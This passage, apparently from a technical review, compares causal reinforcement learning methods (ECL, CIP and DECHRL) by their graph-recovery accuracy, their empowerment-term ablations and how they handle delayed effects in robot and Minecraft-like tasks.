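|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Input tests alone (CDL) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Input tests with ECL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Link penalty alone (REG) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Link penalty with ECL | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GRADER | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

ECL recovered the causal graphs very accurately, but CDL was already so accurate that ECL could improve on it only slightly. ECL's clearest gain was over REG on the full graph, where each object can affect many others, though GRADER scored highest there. In a robot-arm simulation, ECL's graph matched about 90% of the true one.

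ECL's predictions stayed about as accurate when the researchers moved objects to positions that hadn't occurred in training, while dense models did worse. This test only gave the same variables new values, so it doesn't show what happens when the causal links change, as when someone unplugs a lamp. Cao and colleagues list changing dynamics as future work.

The version of ECL with input tests also earned the highest rewards across seven tasks, such as matching colours and stacking blocks. During task learning, it used a curiosity bonus that rewards the agent for visiting states where the causal model predicts worse than the dense one. When the researchers removed this bonus in the colour tasks, rewards were only comparable to CDL's. Most of the extra reward in those tasks therefore seems to come from the bonus rather than from a more accurate graph.

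No experiment keeps the causal model and removes the empowerment step, so the paper can't show that this step improved either the graph or the rewards. On three image-based robot tasks, the researchers replaced the difference in empowerment between models with empowerment under the causal model alone. The agents learned well, but not as well as with the difference.

ECL assumes that the agent observes every relevant variable and that no variable affects another within a single step. If both lamps in the earlier example respond within one step, ECL would draw an arrow from the switch to each lamp in either world. The researchers supplied suitable variables for the colour and robot-arm environments and used a separate network to extract them from images.

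### What happens when the empowerment term is removed

Two later methods include the comparison that ECL lacks. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by several of the same researchers, introduces CIP, whose causal model covers only effects on the task reward. CIP uses an existing algorithm, DirectLiNGAM, to estimate how strongly each state variable and each part of the action affects the reward. It then uses these estimates in two ways.

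It first creates extra training data by taking two recorded transitions and swapping the variables that appear not to affect the reward. This is risky if a variable has no effect on the reward now but will matter later, such as a red light for a car. Swapping can also produce impossible transitions if the swapped variable affects the others.

CIP then adds an empowerment term to the task reward:

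H(A | s) − H(A | s, s′)

A network estimates the second part, as in the 2015 method, by guessing the action from the states before and after it. CIP gives more weight to parts of the action that appear to affect the reward, so a robot gains more from varied, recognisable movements of the joints that matter for its task.

Removing the empowerment term lowered the average score on each of eight walking and balancing tasks. The drop was large on three tasks and less than 3% on the other five. The half-cheetah's score fell from 12,594 to 10,986, about the same as the 10,888 scored by soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm that DIAYN also uses. The score for a hopper learning to stand fell from 936 to 785, and the score for a hopper learning to move fell from 2,846 to 2,270, though results on that last task varied widely between runs.

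These results suggest that empowerment contributed to the reward on some tasks. They don't show whether the causal weights in the empowerment term were necessary, because the comparison has no version with unweighted empowerment. They also don't test whether the weights are correct. DirectLiNGAM assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, but CIP's description of the reward includes Gaussian noise.

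The other method deals with actions whose effects arrive late. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DECHRL*, used two grid worlds, including a simplified Minecraft in which an agent collects wood and stone, makes tools from them and mines ore. Each result appears after a random number of steps. DECHRL learns which variables affect which others and how likely each delay is, and then rewards the agent for subgoals that influence a variable Sⁱ at the time the effect is likely to appear:

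E(Sⁱ) = Σ p(τ) I(O; Sⁱ at time t + τ | s at time t)

Here O is the choice of subgoal and p(τ) is the learned probability of a delay of τ steps. If a stick appears two or three steps after the agent starts making it, looking only one step ahead would miss the effect of the agent's choice. The formula uses the agent's current subgoal policy, so it measures mutual information under that policy, not the maximum that defines empowerment.

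The agent learns causes by pursuing a subgoal such as getting wood, treating success as an intervention on the variable "has wood", and recording what changes afterwards. This isn't an ideal intervention, since the actions that produced the wood may have had other effects. The researchers therefore fit a causal model to separate the subgoal's effects from other changes. They supply the named variables and a maximum delay between cause and effect, and assume that nothing relevant is hidden.

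The researchers compared the learned delays with the true ones in a task with five causal links and four levels of randomness. The method recovered many delays fairly well, with a divergence below 0.5 in 14 of the 20 cases. It recovered some poorly, and the divergence reached 2.06 for mining silver ore at the highest level of randomness. Its success rates were generally higher than those of earlier hierarchical methods, especially with long or unpredictable delays, even though the researchers had trained three of those methods on subgoals in the correct causal order.

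The study also compared versions with and without the empowerment term, both of which learned causal links and delays in the same way. With the term, the agent made a stone axe in 99% of attempts and obtained silver ore in 99%, compared with 83% and 93% without it. Success at the easier subgoals was close to 100% even without the term. The comparison therefore separates the effect of empowerment from that of the causal model, but it covers a single task with short, fairly predictable delays, and the result for the axe varied considerably between runs.
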